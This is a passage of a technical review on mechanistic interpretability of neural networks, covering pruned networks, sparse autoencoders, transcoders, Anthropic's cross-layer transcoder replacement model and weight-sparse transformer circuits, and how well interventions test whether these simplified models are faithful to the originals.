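Asiaee presents the fixed projection as a way to avoid the triviality problem, and it works for pruned networks. The tester can't adjust the map to raise the score, so a high IIA has to come from the two models. A pruned copy of an untrained network might also score well, but that would be correct, because the claim is only that the copy responds like its original. But a fixed map doesn't make the test demanding. With mean replacement in the last hidden layer, the swaps still measured only ordinary output error.

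A fixed projection can miss variables spread over many units. If a reduced model keeps the unit with activation u + w, swapping that unit changes u and w together, so the test can't show what the network does with u alone. A high score supports the claim that the retained units affect the output as they did before the reduction. It doesn't identify the concepts those units represent, or show that any concept has a unit to itself.

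A reduced model that keeps directions instead of units needs a different map, but the map doesn't have to be fitted to the test. If someone reduces a layer to its eight highest-variance directions, those directions already define the map, so the experimenter can fix it before the first swap, with nothing left to tune.

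## Simplified replacements for parts of language models

The pruned networks described so far keep some of the original network's units. Researchers who study language models often replace a layer's units with new variables, called features, because single units are hard to interpret. One unit may respond to several unrelated concepts, and a network may spread one concept over many units. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units.

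### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a layer's activations as a sum of features, each with its own direction. Two units can represent three features with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), as long as only one is active at a time. If the second feature has strength 2, the units' activations are −1 and 1.73. The dot products of these activations with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, which a ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. Multiplying the second direction by 2 then recovers the original activations.

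For a list of activations a, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(Ea + e)

â = Df + d

where f holds the features' strengths and the columns of D hold their directions. Training adjusts E, D and the constants e and d to minimize

‖a − â‖² + φ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty, weighted by φ, that pushes most features to zero on any one input. The result is simpler only in that few features are active at once. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) started with 46,080 features for the 768 activations at one point in GPT-2 small, and ended with a few dozen active on a typical token.

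A transcoder has a similar form to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the computation rather than only describe its result. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Transcoders also carry a new risk, which Olah (2025) describes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*: a transcoder can have understandable features and a low error but still compute the output by a different mechanism from the MLP's.

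### Errors of equal size with unequal effects

Reconstruction error is an activation-matching criterion, so it treats all errors of the same size as equally bad. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) tested whether they are in GPT-2 small. Gurnee replaced the residual stream at one layer with its SAE reconstruction and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions, then repeated the measurement with a random point at the same distance from the original activations.

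Over 2 million tokens, the SAE's errors produced a divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random errors did, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but changing the length alone had almost no effect. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activations at a single token, so errors accumulating over the text can't explain it.

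Gurnee also raised the main objection, that random directions may be too mild a comparison. If a model ignores 500 of its 1,000 dimensions, half the squared length of a random error falls in those dimensions and has no effect. Since KL grows with the square of a small error, the random error raises KL half as much as an equally large error confined to the dimensions the model uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) used random errors that follow the spread of real activations and found that the errors of ordinary SAEs had about the same effect.

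"Pathological" was therefore probably too strong a word. The argument against using reconstruction error as a criterion still holds, because an error's effect depends heavily on its direction as well as its size. SAE errors are also partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear map can predict about half of the error vector from the original activations, and that larger SAEs mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones.

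Another common score, "loss recovered", compares the loss with the SAE in place to the loss with the activations removed. A high score is easy to get. If the loss is 3 in the original model, 4 with the SAE and 13 with the activations set to zero, the SAE recovers 90% of the loss, even though perplexity rises from 20 to 55.

### Training on the output instead

Braun, Taylor and colleagues dropped the reconstruction error and trained SAEs to minimize the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE. They called this end-to-end training. A second version also penalized errors in the activations of later layers. The original model stayed fixed. The table compares three SAEs from the middle of GPT-2 small, which had a loss of 3.139 without an SAE.

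| Trained on | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output divergence and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, each new version raised the loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAEs did, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

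With the purely end-to-end SAE, however, the activations in every later layer were much further from the original model's than with the ordinary SAE, so the model reached nearly the same predictions through different internal states. Adding the penalty on later activations reduced this error almost to the ordinary SAE's level in the later layers and kept most of the gain in output.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains on reconstruction error as usual and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical run. This takes less compute than full end-to-end training and gave slightly larger gains. The paper keeps both terms because reconstruction error doesn't measure what matters for the prediction, and KL alone lets the reconstruction drift, since many activation paths lead to similar outputs.

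A low reconstruction error doesn't determine which features an SAE learns. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that in a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the error stopped improving by epoch 20, while the similarity between features from different random starts kept rising for more than 1,000 further epochs.

### Anthropic's replacement model

The most ambitious replacement so far covers every MLP in a language model at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, built it from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

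ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) f(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

where f(k) holds the features that read at layer k. Training minimizes the squared error of these predictions, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

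When the CLT replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model, this "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. That result is better than it sounds, because the researchers kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, the replacement model is a poor substitute for the original. Each layer's error changes the input to the next, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs.

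To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local" replacement model. They freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalization layers at their values in the original run. They also add back the CLT's reconstruction error at every layer and token position. The local model then exactly matches all the original's activations and logits on that prompt.

The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence of faithfulness. In the toy network, the same procedure would replace unit 3 with 0.4 and then add an error term of 0.1, because the unit is 0.5 on the chosen input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge elsewhere. The error terms stay constant when other parts of the local model change, so they can't reproduce a response that the CLT missed.

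When everything is frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The researchers draw these effects as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and output logits. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum.

### Do interventions have the predicted effects?

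Ameisen and colleagues tested such graphs by changing features in the original model. They computed the MLP outputs with a feature's contribution altered, inserted them over a range of layers, and ran the rest of the model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which is consistent with the separate paths.

For a broader test, they removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72. Both quantities are unsigned, so the correlation doesn't test whether one feature raises or lowers another.

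A second test comes closer to the definition of causal abstraction because it changes both models. The researchers applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes in their internal activations. One layer later, the cosine between the two changes was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means that even the best rescaling of the replacement model's change would leave 36% of the original's squared change unexplained. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers, especially in the size of the changes.

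Larger cross-layer transcoders reconstructed the activations better, but their responses to perturbations were slightly less accurate in direction and much less accurate in size after many layers.

In the language-model tests, a change passes through many nonlinear layers, and a fairly good match after one layer can deteriorate badly. These tests also compare activations at intermediate layers, whereas IIA measures only the final answer. Asiaee's tests on small vision networks couldn't have revealed this deterioration because they intervened on the last hidden layer, where mean replacement leaves the logit error unchanged under every swap.

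In other respects, these tests are less strict than an interchange test. An interchange test on "36+59=" could copy in the features for a number ending in 7 and require the model to answer 96. When the features for 6 were suppressed, the model answered 98. The graph correctly indicated which part of the answer would change, but not what it would change to. Suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits.

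The values are also less natural than those in an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to a value it takes on a real input. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal strength to change the answer, although a CLT feature is never negative without intervention. In the case studies, they usually changed hand-picked groups of features and typically reported the layer range with the largest effect. These choices make confirmation easier to obtain than under a fixed intervention distribution.

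Some confirmations are almost automatic because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same linear weights that the graph records. The researchers explain that the real test is whether effects further down the chain appear as predicted. Both models also keep the attention patterns of the unperturbed run, so the tests miss any effect that works by changing where the model attends. Such changes can be the main part of the computation. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it recognized 1945 as correct.

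### The same outputs by another mechanism

Olah built a small example in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism. The original layer outputs the absolute value of each input, using one ReLU unit for positive values and one for negative values. On varied data, the transcoder finds the same units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere.

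The ordinary solution needs three active features for this input. The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of three, so the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognizes the whole pattern and produces all three outputs at once, although the original has no such unit.

Suppose the extra feature's strength is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 and it adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input its strength is 1, so it gives the correct outputs, (1, 1, 1). If x₁ falls to 0.9, the original gives (0.9, 1, 1), but this feature alone gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Olah found that penalizing differences between the two models' derivatives removed the extra feature in this example, but described the result as very preliminary.

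CLTs can also be unfaithful because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes "exactly one of a and b, and exactly one of c and d". The first layer checks the two pairs, and the second combines the results. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table from the inputs directly to the final answer.

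Tests on ordinary inputs can't expose this, because the CLT is right on all of them, but an intervention can. If both conditions hold, setting the first layer's result for a and b to zero changes the original model's answer to "false". The CLT's answer stays "true", because nothing in it uses that intermediate result. Transcoders trained for each layer separately kept the two-step structure, because a feature could write only to its own layer.

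The usual penalty favors such shortcuts. It depends on the combined length of a feature's output vectors, which only doubles when the feature writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one. Activating a separate feature in each layer incurs a larger penalty. In line with this, a CLT for GPT-2 had over three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout.

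Per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) suggested different accounts of how the language model Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software licence. The per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, while the CLT showed something closer to pure memorization. Changing the verb features altered the model's output on an invented licence as well, which favours the first account. But the true mechanism is unknown, and the researchers accept that the CLT's account could be right in this case.

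### Replacement models in 2026

Newer replacement models score better on measures computed from the attribution graph. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that passes through features rather than error terms. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for each node whose inputs come mostly from features.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts. Its own design, which lets the number of active features vary between layers, had the highest replacement score, 0.617, and a completeness of 0.902. With the same number of active features, per-layer transcoders scored 0.04 lower on replacement and 0.008 lower on completeness. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores measure how much of the local replacement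 model runs through features. They involve no intervention on the original model, so the lookup table in the Boolean example would score very well.

Output agreement varies more. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model stayed close to its normal accuracy when CLTs replaced the last few MLPs, but lost accuracy when they replaced every MLP for every part of the image. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the original's top token 98.7% of the time. Anthropic's 50% was measured on predictions deliberately chosen to be uncertain, so the two figures aren't comparable.

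The 98.7% agreement also doesn't rule out a poor decomposition as the reason the researchers found no circuit for one memory function in this model, though they concluded that it did. A replacement can match the outputs and still omit an intermediate step, as the CLT in the Boolean example did.

### Circuits in sparse-weight transformers

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to simplify. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. For each of 20 simple tasks on Python code, the researchers learned which nodes (units and single channels) to keep, replaced the others with their mean values, and looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from dense models of equal overall quality. The circuit for closing a string with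 the correct quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

The best evidence for these circuits is a successful prediction about new inputs. One circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. If the full, unpruned model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

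These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of equal ability, so the researchers also tried using a sparse model as a reduced model of a dense one. They trained it together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble that for a single one and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model, the dense model's probability of producing a single mark rose steeply. A second test, on colons and line breaks, had a weaker effect. These tests are close to interchange tests because the changed value resembles one from another input, but the researchers reported only a couple of chosen examples.

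*Sparse Transformer* (2026) measured circuits for 16 individual prompts. Circuits of 20 neurons gave the target word an average of 1.01 times its original probability, and 14 of the 16 gave it at least 0.95 times. Removing the circuit cut the probability to a median of 0.12 times the original, but the probability stayed high for some prompts, which indicates redundant pathways. Each circuit was fitted to a single prompt and had to produce only one answer, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would respond to a different prompt.

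Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then showed that the pruning method can find circuits that the model doesn't use. Drori pruned for a circuit that continues "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and continues the same sentence about a man with "is". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he" as the answers, took about 10 nodes.

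Some nodes changed their function after pruning. One node responded to male names in the original model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit. In another case, the original attended strongly to the name, while the circuit attended equally to every word and relied on nodes that were active only on names.

The pruned circuits failed most clearly on new inputs. The task was to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned on sentences where the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right 89% of the time on these sentences and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, and many of the circuits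 from those 77 runs gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

These models had two layers. The original study set removed nodes to their mean values. Drori set them to zero because that gave smaller circuits, but accepts that mean values might have given more faithful ones. The results therefore don't refute the published circuits, but they show that a small, readable circuit with a low loss can misdescribe the network.

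A commenter on Drori's post suggested that this happens because, with so many nodes to choose from, pruning can remove a set whose effects happen to cancel in the way the task requires. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which discarded nodes to remove and which to leave running, and to accept a circuit only if it works under the worst choice. The adversary would have to make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise on particular inputs.
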